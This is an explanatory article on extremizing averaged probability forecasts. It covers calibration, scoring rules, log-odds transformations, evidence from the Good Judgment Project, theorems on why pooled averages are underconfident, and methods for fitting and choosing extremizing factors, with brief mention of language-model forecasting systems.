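# Extremizing: correcting the underconfidence of averaged probability forecasts

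## What extremizing does to a pooled forecast

Extremizing corrects a probability forecast that combines several opinions by moving it further from 0.5, toward 1 if it is already high and toward 0 if it is already low. Researchers developed the method on human forecasts of political and economic events, and builders of forecasting systems now also use it on the averaged answers of language models.

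Suppose five analysts who have read different reports each put the chance that a government will fall before the end of the year at about 80%. Over a few years, the group averages 80% on a hundred such questions, and 90 of the events happen. Its forecasts were too close to 50%, so a reader who knew this record could reasonably treat its next 80% as 90%. Extremizing makes that adjustment by formula. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues that averages fall short in this way partly because random error pulls them toward 50% and partly because each analyst hedges against evidence that only the others have.

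### Calibration, sharpness and scoring

The problem with the group's 80% is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The five analysts' pooled probabilities are underconfident, meaning they are less extreme than the frequencies justify. An overconfident forecaster makes the opposite error, such as giving a 95% chance to events that happen 80% of the time.

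Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. Both are calibrated, but the second forecaster's forecasts are much sharper, meaning they lie further from the base rate (the share of comparable events that happen, here 30%). Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed judging forecasts by how sharp they are, subject to calibration. Extremizing usually makes a forecast sharper, but whether it also improves calibration depends on whether the forecast was underconfident.

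The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 when it does not. The rain forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and the sharper one averages 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

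For the analysts, 90 events at 0.04 and 10 at 0.64 average out to 0.100. Had they said 90% each time, they would have scored 0.090. More generally, if events happen with frequency q and the forecast is always p, the average Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second depends only on the events, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a number other than the one they believe. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the Brier score, from 1950, as its first example.

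Some studies report Brier scores twice as large because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no". *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains that a 90% forecast scored this way gets 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Halving these gives 0.01 and 0.81 on the scale above.

The logarithmic score, the main alternative to the Brier score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. This score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, which matters because extremizing makes forecasts more confident. If extremizing turns 95% into 99.7% and the event fails to happen, the Brier score for that question rises from 0.90 to 0.99, while the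 logarithmic score nearly doubles, from 3.0 to 5.9. A forecast of 100% for an event that fails to happen gets an infinite logarithmic score.

### Odds, log odds and the three common pools

Extremizing is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 80% to 4, 95% to 19 and 99% to 99. The log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%, and they have no upper or lower limit.

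On this scale the step from 95% to 99% (1.65) is longer than the step from 50% to 80% (1.39), because misses fall from one in 20 to one in 100. Log odds also make it simple to add new evidence to a forecast. If a forecaster learns something that is twice as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, Bayes' rule doubles the odds, which adds the same amount to the log odds wherever the forecaster started.

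Pooling means combining several probabilities for one event into a single one. Take three forecasters who say 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70.

The mean, or linear pool, of the three probabilities is 0.88. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls it the most popular method and quotes earlier researchers who found that it did about as well as more complex methods. The median is the middle forecast, 0.95, and would not change if the lowest forecast fell from 0.70 to 0.40.

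The geometric mean of odds multiplies the three odds (99 × 19 × 2.33 = 4,389) and takes the cube root, 16.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives the same answer, so the method is also called the mean of log odds or the logarithmic pool. The result here is higher than the mean of the probabilities because the gap between 0.95 and 0.99, only 0.04 in probability, is large in log odds.

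Averaging log odds is so sensitive to extreme forecasts that a single forecast of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log odds, determines the pooled result. The usual fix is to replace 0 and 1 with values like 0.01 and 0.99. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues know of no principled way to choose these values, and instead average the probabilities first and convert only the mean to log odds.

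In practice, the choice of pooling rule can matter less than the example suggests. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared pooling rules on 1,121 pairs of language models. The mean beat both models in 471 pairs, and the mean of log odds beat both in 470.

The choice of pool makes no difference for the five analysts. When they all say 80%, each of the three pools returns 80%. None can produce a number outside the range of the individual forecasts, so getting to 90% takes a further step.

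### The transformation

The simplest further step would be to stretch the distance from 50%, but doubling that distance turns 80% into 110%. The standard formula avoids the problem. With p for the pooled probability and a for the extremizing factor, the new probability is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

The new chance that the event does not happen is (1 − p)^a over the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves new odds of (p/(1 − p))^a, the old odds raised to the power a. Taking logarithms turns the power into a product:

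new log odds = a × old log odds.

The formula multiplies the pooled log odds by a. Any log odds value corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the result is always a valid probability. A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. A factor below 1 pulls it toward 50%, which is the right adjustment for an overconfident pool. Powell and colleagues call this anti-extremizing.

| Pooled probability | Log odds | Log odds × 2 | Probability with a = 2 | Probability with a = 0.5 |
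|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −2.77 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 5.89 | 0.997 | 0.81 |

In the last row, extremizing with a = 2 moves the forecast from 0.95 to 0.997. This is the smallest change in probability of the four rows, but it cuts the stated chance that the event won't happen from one in 20 to one in 362.

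Doubling the log odds moves the analysts' forecast from 0.80 to 0.94, above the 90% their record supports, but still improves their Brier score from 0.100 to 0.092. A factor of about 1.6 would give a forecast of 90% and a score of 0.090. If only 80 of the hundred events had happened, the same doubling would have worsened their score from 0.160 to 0.180. A forecaster cannot tell from the formula which situation applies. The factor is a free choice, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* counts this among the reasons to be sceptical of the method.

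The order of pooling and extremizing also matters when forecasts are pooled by their mean. With a = 2, averaging 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 and then extremizing gives 0.98, while extremizing each forecast before averaging gives 0.95. The order doesn't matter with the mean of log odds, because multiplying the log odds by a before or after averaging gives the same result. Ungar, Mellers and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, tried both orders on thousands of human forecasters and found that averaging first worked much better.

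The formula also treats 50% as the neutral point, which is wrong for many questions. If coups succeed in 5% of comparable cases and a group says 20%, the group has found reasons to think this coup is unusually likely to succeed. Doubling the log odds lowers the forecast to 6%, almost back to the base rate. Some versions therefore push forecasts away from the base rate instead of away from 50%.

### From choice under risk to a forecasting tournament

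The formula is older than its use on pooled forecasts. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, trace it to Uday Karmarkar's 1978 work on how people choose between gambles. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The formula reproduces that habit when its exponent is below 1 and undoes it when the exponent is above 1.

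In 1994 the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu studied how random error can make the same judgments look overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in another. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) lists their paper among the early uses of extremizing. In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (2000), Ariely, Au and colleagues tested what averaging does under different conditions. Theory predicted that the average of independent estimates would be highly diagnostic, meaning strong evidence about the outcome, and that the average of estimates differing only by random error could be well calibrated without adjustment. The results broadly supported both predictions, and averaging the estimates of as few as two to six judges brought a substantial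 improvement. Extremizing can improve an average that is highly diagnostic but still a moderate probability.

The large test came from Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a program that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast world events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of them, the Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. One question was who would become president of Russia in 2012. Volunteers could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and IARPA scored the teams by Brier score, averaged over days and questions. IARPA released the project's data publicly in 2017, which is one reason so much later work on extremizing uses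 data from this tournament.

The individual volunteers were, if anything, slightly overconfident. The 2014 paper on the tournament's first two years reports that forecasts of 100% made early in a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time. Yet the project's best algorithm pushed the pooled forecast further from 50%. Ungar and colleagues describe an early version that took a weighted mean, favouring recent forecasts and stronger forecasters, and then transformed it with an exponent between 3 and 4. An exponent of 3 turns 80% into 98.5%. The transformation helped most of the adjustments they compared, and the plain median came a close second to the transformed mean. They did not expect exponents of 3 to 4 to suit every problem.

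The project won, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that its best algorithms outperformed the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The algorithms were also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, but extremizing did not affect that figure because it never moves a forecast across 50%. They attribute a 35% gain over unweighted averaging to the extremizing algorithm, and gains of roughly 10% each to recruitment, training and teamwork. But the algorithm also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to better forecasters, so part of the 35% may come from those steps.

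Researchers have since applied the formula to language model forecasts, with mixed results. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averages several model forecasts per question and then applies Platt scaling, a similar formula that multiplies log odds by a slope and can add a constant. The scaling brought the system level with superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its top 2% of forecasters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of another set of averaged model forecasts by √3, which turns 80% into 92%. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

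## Finding out why the pooled forecast is too cautious

Two forecasters predict whether bills will pass in a parliament that passes half of all bills, so the base rate is 50%. One has a source in the governing party and the other has a source in the opposition. Each source is right 80% of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently. Each forecaster says 80% when their source expects the bill to pass and 20% when their source expects it to fail. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

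| The two forecasts | How often | Average | Share of bills that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The 94% follows from Bayes' rule. A source is four times as likely to predict success for a bill that will pass as for one that will fail, so two such predictions multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, and odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. The right extremizing factor in this case is exactly 2. Each forecaster alone has a Brier score of 0.160. Their average scores 0.131, and replacing its 80% and 20% with 94% and 6% lowers the score to 0.118.

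If both forecasters had called the same source, they would always agree, and 80% would be the right forecast. The five analysts' 80% forecasts came true 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. With a base rate of 50% and five independent sources, the odds would have been 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The lower odds suggest that the analysts had much of their reading in common, but not all of it.

### Why the average cannot be calibrated

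Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that the problem is general. If forecasters are individually calibrated and do not always give identical forecasts, any average of their forecasts with fixed positive weights is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. The theorem does not require independent evidence or a base rate of 50%.

The proof uses properties of squared error. Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), m the base rate and P the weighted average of the forecasts. Let D, the measure of disagreement, be the weighted mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and P. E[ ] is the average over many questions.

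1. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score is m − E[p²]. The squared error is Y − 2pY + p², because Y² = Y. Calibration makes the average of pY equal to the average of p², which leaves m − E[p²].
2. The weighted average of the forecasters' scores is therefore m − E[P²] − D, because the mean of the squared forecasts exceeds the square of their mean by their spread.
3. The pooled forecast beats that average score by another D. This is a general property of squared error and holds for any set of forecasts. The pool's score is m − E[P²] − 2D.
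4. If the pool were calibrated, step 1 would apply to it and its score would be m − E[P²]. The two scores match only if D is zero, meaning that the forecasters never disagree.

For the two forecasters with separate sources, D is 0.029. Their average scores 0.131, while a calibrated forecaster who said 80%, 50% and 20% as often as the average does would score 0.189, so the average is more accurate than you would expect from its cautious probabilities.

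The same algebra shows that the pooled forecast is, on average, too close to the base rate. The straight line that best predicts the outcome from the pooled forecast passes through the base rate and has a slope of 1 + D/Var(P), where Var(P) is the variance of the pooled forecast. This slope is always above 1. In the example it is 1.47, so when the pooled forecast is 30 points from the base rate, the line's prediction is 44 points from it.

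Ranjan and Gneiting proposed correcting the error with the beta transformation, a function that pushes the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

The theorem is about the average over many questions, and a pooled forecast can be right on most of them. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives an example with a die. Two people estimate the chance that a roll is even. One learns only whether it is a 1, and the other only whether it is a 6. On a roll of 2, 3, 4 or 5, they say 60% and 40%, and their average of 50% is right. The average is too cautious only on a 1 or a 6. On a 1, for example, they say 0% and 40%, and the average of 20% is too high because one of them already knows the roll is odd.

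### Too close to the base rate

In the example of the bills, the base rate was 50%. When the base rate is different, moving a forecast away from 50% can be the wrong correction. Satopää describes two calibrated doctors who each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. He argues that someone who saw both results would be more confident than 90%. That is true if fewer than 90% of such patients are healthy. If the tests err independently, the combined odds are the product of the two doctors' odds divided by the odds of the base rate, because both doctors' forecasts already include the base rate and it should count only once.

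| Share of such patients who are healthy | Combined forecast from 90% and 90% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% |

In the last row, each test is mildly bad news, and the two together are worse. The attempted coup discussed earlier is the opposite case. Its base rate is 5%, so two independent forecasts of 20% should combine to 54%, but doubling the log odds of their average gives 6%.

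*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* traces the caution of the average to this double counting. In a loan example based on one of its models, two analysts start with the same background knowledge, equivalent to having seen two loans, one of which defaulted. Each then sees two more loans that the other does not, and all four default. Each analyst has now seen three defaults in four loans and forecasts a 75% chance of default. Together they have seen five defaults in six loans, which supports a forecast of 83%. Averaging their forecasts gives 75%, the same as counting the two background loans twice, for six defaults in eight.

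Satopää instead says that the average gives full weight to shared information and too little to what only one forecaster knows. For example, a company might usually sell 100,000 units a year. Two analysts both know that an advertising campaign will add 10,000. One also knows that a new shop will add 6,000, and the other knows that a rival's closure will add 4,000. They forecast 116,000 and 114,000, which average to 115,000, but all the information together points to 120,000. The average includes the whole effect of the campaign but only half the effect of the shop and the closure. The accounts are compatible because an average that gives private evidence too little weight stays too close to whatever the forecasters had in common, including the base rate.

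This also explains why averaging works so well in some famous cases. At a fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people tried to guess how much an ox weighed. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Everyone had looked at the same animal, so the errors cancelled and there was little private information for averaging to lose.

Switching to another kind of average does not solve the problem. Satopää proves that, when forecasters are calibrated and have finite information, a pooling method fails to use all the information in their forecasts if its result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree. This applies to the usual trimmed means and the mean of log odds, and in most realistic cases to the median.

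### Random error and private ignorance

The theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, but people make random errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Jonathan Baron and colleagues, 2014) argues that these errors also make the mean too cautious, because a forecast near 0 or 1 has much more room to err toward the middle of the scale than toward the end.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 95%, and three forecasters read it with errors of −2, 0 and +2 in log odds. They say 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The errors cancel in log odds, but the mean of the probabilities is 89%, and restoring it to 95% would take an extremizing factor of about 1.4. The median is 95%. Averaging the log odds also gives 95% here, though Baron and colleagues say only that this method "arguably" escapes the effect. If the evidence had supported 50%, the same errors would have produced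 forecasts of 12%, 50% and 88%, and their mean would have been the correct 50%.

Their other reason is that forecasters allow for what they do not know. A forecaster with one good source stops at 80% because the source might be wrong or something else might intervene. That is sensible for an individual, but a colleague may have the missing information. If five people each say 60% based on separate evidence and the base rate is 50%, someone with all the evidence could say 88%. The median and the mean of log odds would both still be 60%, because all five forecasts are 60%.

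Random error affects the mean much more than the median, so comparing the two can help distinguish the causes. This is done by fitting an extremizing factor to each, using the same past questions. If random error were the only problem, the median would need a factor near 1 and the mean a larger one. Both would need extremizing if the only problem were private ignorance. The comparison has to cover many questions because, on any single question, a few well-informed people with extreme forecasts can also pull the mean away from the median.

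Baron and colleagues tried this on data from the Good Judgment Project and found that the same formula could roughly remove both distortions, with different factors for the mean and the median. Han and Budescu reported that the median needed less extremizing than the mean, and that groups of experts needed less than groups of non-experts. The lower factor for the median suggests that random error was part of the problem. The project's early tests, in which the plain median came close to the transformed mean, also suggest this. The result for experts is harder to interpret because experts may make smaller errors, feel less ignorant or know the same things as one another.

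### How much the forecasters' evidence overlaps

A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Two observers who see this flip each put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, and the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they had instead watched separate flips of the same coin, both landing heads, each would still say 2/3, but the right pooled forecast would be 4/5. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use this example to show that the forecasts alone don't determine the right answer, so the person combining them has to know or assume something about how the evidence overlaps.

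A long record sometimes supplies the missing information. In an example from *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), two calibrated experts make daily forecasts over a period divided into three equal parts.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 says | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2 says | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The event happens | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Calibration alone determines the bottom row. Expert 1 says 2/3 only in the last third, so the event must happen on two-thirds of those days. Expert 2's forecasts determine the first third in the same way. Expert 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, and the first third already has enough events to make that forecast calibrated over both, so the event never happens in the middle third, when both experts say 1/3. In other cases, such as the coins, several answers fit the same calibrated forecasts.

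Satopää and his co-authors therefore model the overlap directly, in their partial information model. They treat all the evidence about an event as a pool of tiny pieces, with positive values for evidence in favor and negative values for evidence against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the probability of the event given that sum. A forecaster who sees nothing reports 50%, and one who sees everything reports 0% or 100%.

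In the simplest version, each of N forecasters uses the same share δ of the evidence, and any two have a proportion λ of theirs in common. The model averages the forecasts on the probit scale, which resembles log odds but comes from the normal curve, and multiplies the result by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The quantity γ is roughly the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth. Two people with nothing in common count as two, and two with identical evidence count as one, in which case the multiplier is 1 and the average stands. For two forecasters who both say 70%, the formula gives:

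| Share of the evidence each uses | No overlap | Half in common | 90% in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| 45% | 99% | 79% | 71% |

Forecasts increase from top to bottom in the first column because the pair knows more in total. Two people who each use a different 45% of the evidence have covered 90% of it between them, so little remains that could prove them wrong. Overlap matters more than the amount each person knows. When the forecasters have 90% of their evidence in common, the right forecast stays close to 70%.

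The right correction also varies from question to question. Satopää and colleagues compare the averaged forecast with that of an imaginary forecaster who has everyone's evidence. If the forecasters have unequal amounts of information, the average is more likely than not to need extremizing, but extremizing will always make it worse on some questions.

They tested the model on 44 superforecasters who predicted 123 events in the second year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The model estimated δ and λ for each event from the forecasts alone. This is possible because better-informed forecasts tend to lie further from 50% and forecasters with overlapping evidence tend to give similar numbers. Its Brier score was 0.123, against 0.132 for the mean and 0.128 for the mean of log odds. The gain is modest and the sample small. The model also assumes a base rate of 50%, although only 23 of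 the events happened.

The project's wider data fit the idea of overlapping information better than the idea that knowledgeable groups always need more extremizing. Teams of superforecasters often needed little or none, and forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also needed less. In the model, greater knowledge calls for more extremizing if the overlap stays the same, but overlap usually grows with knowledge. Two people who each use 90% of the available evidence, for example, must have most of it in common. Superforecasters also discussed their findings in their teams, so each may already have used most of what the others knew before forecasting.

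The model treats every difference between forecasters as a difference in information. Satopää warns that if some of the differences are random error, the model will overfit to that error. Averaging reduces error but cannot combine information. Forecasters in real crowds differ in both information and random error, and Satopää describes work on a method that would move between the model and averaging according to how much of the disagreement is error.

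### Overconfident individuals

Suppose the two forecasters with separate sources are overconfident and say 95% or 5% instead of 80% or 20%. Their sources are still right only 80% of the time, so each forecaster's own Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.183. But when they agree, their average is now 95%, close to the 94% that the evidence supports, and when they disagree it is still 50%. Extremizing would worsen this average, which already scores 0.118, as good as the recalibrated forecast and better than the 0.131 scored by the calibrated pair's average.

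The cancellation depends on the forecasters having separate sources. If both call the same source and say 95%, the average is 95% but the bill passes only 80% of the time, so the pool needs a factor below 1. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl describe the same pattern for linear pools in general. A pool tends toward underconfidence as its forecasters become more diverse, but it stays overconfident when they are individually overconfident and not very diverse.

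Han and Budescu cite many studies in which individuals' probabilities were mostly overconfident, and they add evidence from economists who forecast for the European Central Bank. Once the outcome of each forecast was known, they calculated the extremizing factor that would have given it the best score. The median factor was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so typical inflation and unemployment forecasts were somewhat too extreme. The factors varied enormously because each was fitted to a single outcome. The mean for inflation was 7.1 because a minority of forecasts would have gained from very strong extremizing.

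The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were also slightly overconfident, but their average still needed extremizing. Their errors and the differences in what they knew evidently outweighed their overconfidence. People with similar training who read the same reports might not disagree enough for that to happen.

### What to ask about a crowd

It is most useful to find out what information each forecaster has. Five forecasts of 80% could come from five independent investigations or from one newspaper article that everyone has read. Asking forecasters for their main sources and reasons can help distinguish these cases. *Tell Me Why* (2025), which studies how to reward people for explaining their forecasts, notes that overlapping information limits what a group can learn just by exchanging beliefs.

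How much information forecasters share depends partly on how they work. People who discuss a question before answering have already pooled some of what they know, so their average needs less correction than that of people who worked separately. Statistical models can share information too, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* points out that they often pick up similar features from their training data. Five answers from one language model given the same articles probably contain little private evidence, so random error would be the main reason to extremize their mean, and taking the median might be enough.

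It also helps to check the individuals' past forecasts separately from the group's. If people's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time, their average forecast could be too high, too low or about right, depending on how much of their evidence they share.

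## Choosing a correction and fitting it

Five forecasters put the chance of an event at 60%, 70%, 75%, 85% and 90%. Their forecasts average 76.0%, and averaging their log odds instead gives a probability of 77.8%. If each forecaster knows something the others don't, both figures are probably too low. A correction could raise them to 82% or to 98%, depending on how the forecasts are averaged, which formula and reference point are used, and where the extremizing factor comes from.

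The pooling method is chosen first because an extremizing factor fitted to one method can be wrong for another. The mean of the probabilities usually needs a larger factor than the mean of log odds because random error pulls it toward 50%.

### Correcting the mean with a beta curve

Ranjan and Gneiting, who proved in 2010 that averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious, designed their correction for the mean. Their beta-transformed linear pool takes a weighted average of the forecasts, x, and replaces it with

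H(x) = ∫₀ˣ t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1) dt / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the same integral taken from 0 to 1. Dividing by it makes the curve run from 0 to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. When α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric and leaves 50% where it is. If both are 1, it leaves every forecast unchanged, and larger values push forecasts further from 50%. Requiring α = β ≥ 1 therefore allows extremizing but rules out pulling forecasts toward 50% or shifting them all in one direction.

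With α = β = 2, the formula simplifies to 3x² − 2x³, and the five forecasters' mean of 0.76 becomes 0.855. An α of 2 is a weaker correction than an extremizing factor of 2, which would turn 0.76 into 0.909. Multiplying the log odds by about 1.5 would give the same 0.855.

Maximum likelihood estimation gives α and, if wanted, the weights. The fitted α maximizes the product, over past questions, of the corrected probabilities of what actually happened. This is equivalent to minimizing the average logarithmic score.

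When Ranjan and Gneiting tested the method on forecasts of rain in the United States, it did better than the uncorrected average. A crowd whose members share much of their evidence should need a milder curve than α = 2. With a fitted α of 1.5, for example, the five forecasters' average would move from 76% to 82%, about as far as with an extremizing factor of 1.3.

### Correcting the mean of log odds

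Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, started from a model of how people arrive at a probability. Each forecaster has some sense of the true probability but reports it too cautiously and with random error:

forecaster's log odds = true log odds / a + error.

Everyone shares the same a, which measures the caution. The errors are independent and follow a normal curve centred on zero, with the same spread for everyone. Under these assumptions, the most likely value of "true log odds / a" is the one with the smallest total squared distance from the forecasters' log odds, which is their mean. Multiplying by a removes the caution:

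estimated true log odds = a × mean of the forecasters' log odds.

The five forecasters' log odds are 0.41, 0.85, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.20, with a mean of 1.26. If a is 2, the estimate is 2.51, or 92.5%.

The forecasts on a single question are not enough to estimate the correction factor a. The same five forecasts could come from people who report a 77.8% chance without undue caution or from people who halve the log odds of a 92.5% chance. Only a record of past outcomes can distinguish these cases. The fitted a also reflects anything else that makes the pool too cautious or too bold, including private evidence, so it is specific to the crowd and questions used to fit it.

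Satopää and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, and it beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. They considered it resistant to overfitting because it has only one parameter. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) used the same method with a factor of 2, following their recommendation.

This correction is a special case of Platt scaling. If G is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, its logarithm is the mean of their log odds. Extremizing gives new log odds of

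a × log G,

while Platt scaling of the same pooled forecast gives

slope × log G + intercept.

Raising G, the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, to the power a is the same as logistic recalibration with slope a and intercept 0. For the five forecasters, G is 3.51. Squaring it gives odds of 12.3, so both methods give a probability of 92.5% when a is 2. *AIA Forecaster* includes a longer derivation, in which the intercept appears as a constant that multiplies the odds. Any statistics package can therefore fit an extremizing factor, which is the slope in a logistic regression of past outcomes on pooled log odds with no intercept.

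### A fixed factor when there is no track record

A new group has no past outcomes to fit. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert*, looked for a factor that would perform reasonably well however the forecasters' evidence happened to overlap. They studied estimates of any numerical quantity and assumed that the person combining them knows the prior, meaning the expected value before anyone sees specific evidence. Their rule takes the mean of n estimates and multiplies its distance from the prior by

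d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

In an example based on theirs, economic growth has averaged 3% a year and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean is 1.33%, 1.67 points below the 3% prior. For three forecasts d is 1.42, so the rule places the estimate 2.36 points below the prior, at 0.64%.

They judged a method by how much it reduces squared error compared with reporting the prior. They compared this with the reduction that someone with all the forecasters' evidence would achieve. Their theorems guarantee at least the following shares of that reduction.

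| Forecasters | Factor d | Share guaranteed by the mean | Share guaranteed after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 25% | 31% |

These are worst cases, and a group will often do better. As n grows, d rises toward √3, about 1.73. Neyman and Roughgarden note that their factor is consistent with the empirical findings in Satopää and Ungar's *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015).

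The factor stays modest because it has to work for very different groups. Suppose the quantity is the sum of five numbers, each with a prior mean of zero, and each of five forecasters sees a different one. If the numbers are independent, the right factor is 5, because adding the five estimates gives the exact answer. If the numbers are always identical, every forecaster already knows the total and the right factor is 1. Someone who cannot tell which case applies has to compromise, and no single factor can guarantee more than 56% of the possible improvement in both. Someone who knows something about how much the forecasters' information overlaps can therefore do better than the formula, which accounts for the number of forecasters but not for where their evidence came from.

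The guarantee also depends on an assumption that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, when two groups of forecasters both learn a further piece of evidence, the first group must not get worse at predicting the second group's forecast. This rules out evidence that is useful only in combination. For example, two people might each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and forecast whether the digits differ. Each can only say 50%, although the two digits together determine the answer, and no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

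The theorem applies to probabilities because a probability is the expected value of an outcome scored 1 or 0. It covers a linear correction that moves the mean of the probabilities away from a known base rate. If the base rate is 50%, the five forecasters' mean of 76% moves to 50 + 1.53 × 26, or about 90%.

Extremizing probabilities linearly can push them past 100%. Multiplying the mean of the log odds by d avoids this and moves the five forecasters' combined forecast from 77.8% to 87.2%. The theorem does not cover this version, because it concerns squared error in the quantity itself, and the log odds of an outcome that has happened are infinite. Only tests on real questions can justify applying the theorem's factor to log odds.

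### Which point to move away from

So far, the log odds formulas have pushed forecasts away from 50%. To use another reference point, subtract its log odds before multiplying and add them back afterwards:

new log odds = reference log odds + a × (pooled log odds − reference log odds).

Suppose a group forecasts 45% on a question from a set in which 36% of events happen. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers the forecast to 42.5% if the reference point is 50%, but raises it to 49.7% if the reference point is 36%. The choice of reference point therefore determines whether 45% counts as evidence for the event or against it. If the forecasters all started from the base rate, 45% means that they found evidence for the event, so 36% is the right reference point.

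The choice of reference point matters less when the forecast is far from both candidates. Extremizing the five forecasters' 77.8% by a factor of 1.53 gives 87.2% when measured from 50% and 90.3% when measured from 36%.

A base rate is useful as a reference point only if it applies to the question being forecast. Rewording "Will the government fall?" as "Will the government survive?" turns a base rate of 10% into one of 90%. If a question set mixes both wordings at random, about half the answers will be yes, and the overall base rate won't help predict the answer to any particular question. An advantage of using 50% as the reference point is that reversing a question's wording doesn't change the correction.

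The forecasters may also share a starting point that differs from any historical frequency. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, estimate this starting point by asking each person for their own probability and their guess at the average of everyone else's. Someone whose private evidence points neither way should expect the others' average to match their own forecast, while someone with strong private evidence should expect it to be closer to the shared starting point than their own forecast is.

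Suppose people who say 50% guess that the others average 62%, while those who say 80% guess 74%. On a straight line through these two points, a person's own forecast equals their guess of the others' average at 70%, so 70% is the estimated starting point. If the group's average is 60%, the group's private evidence points against the event. With a factor of 1.5, extremizing from 70% lowers the forecast to 55%, while extremizing from 50% raises it to 65%.

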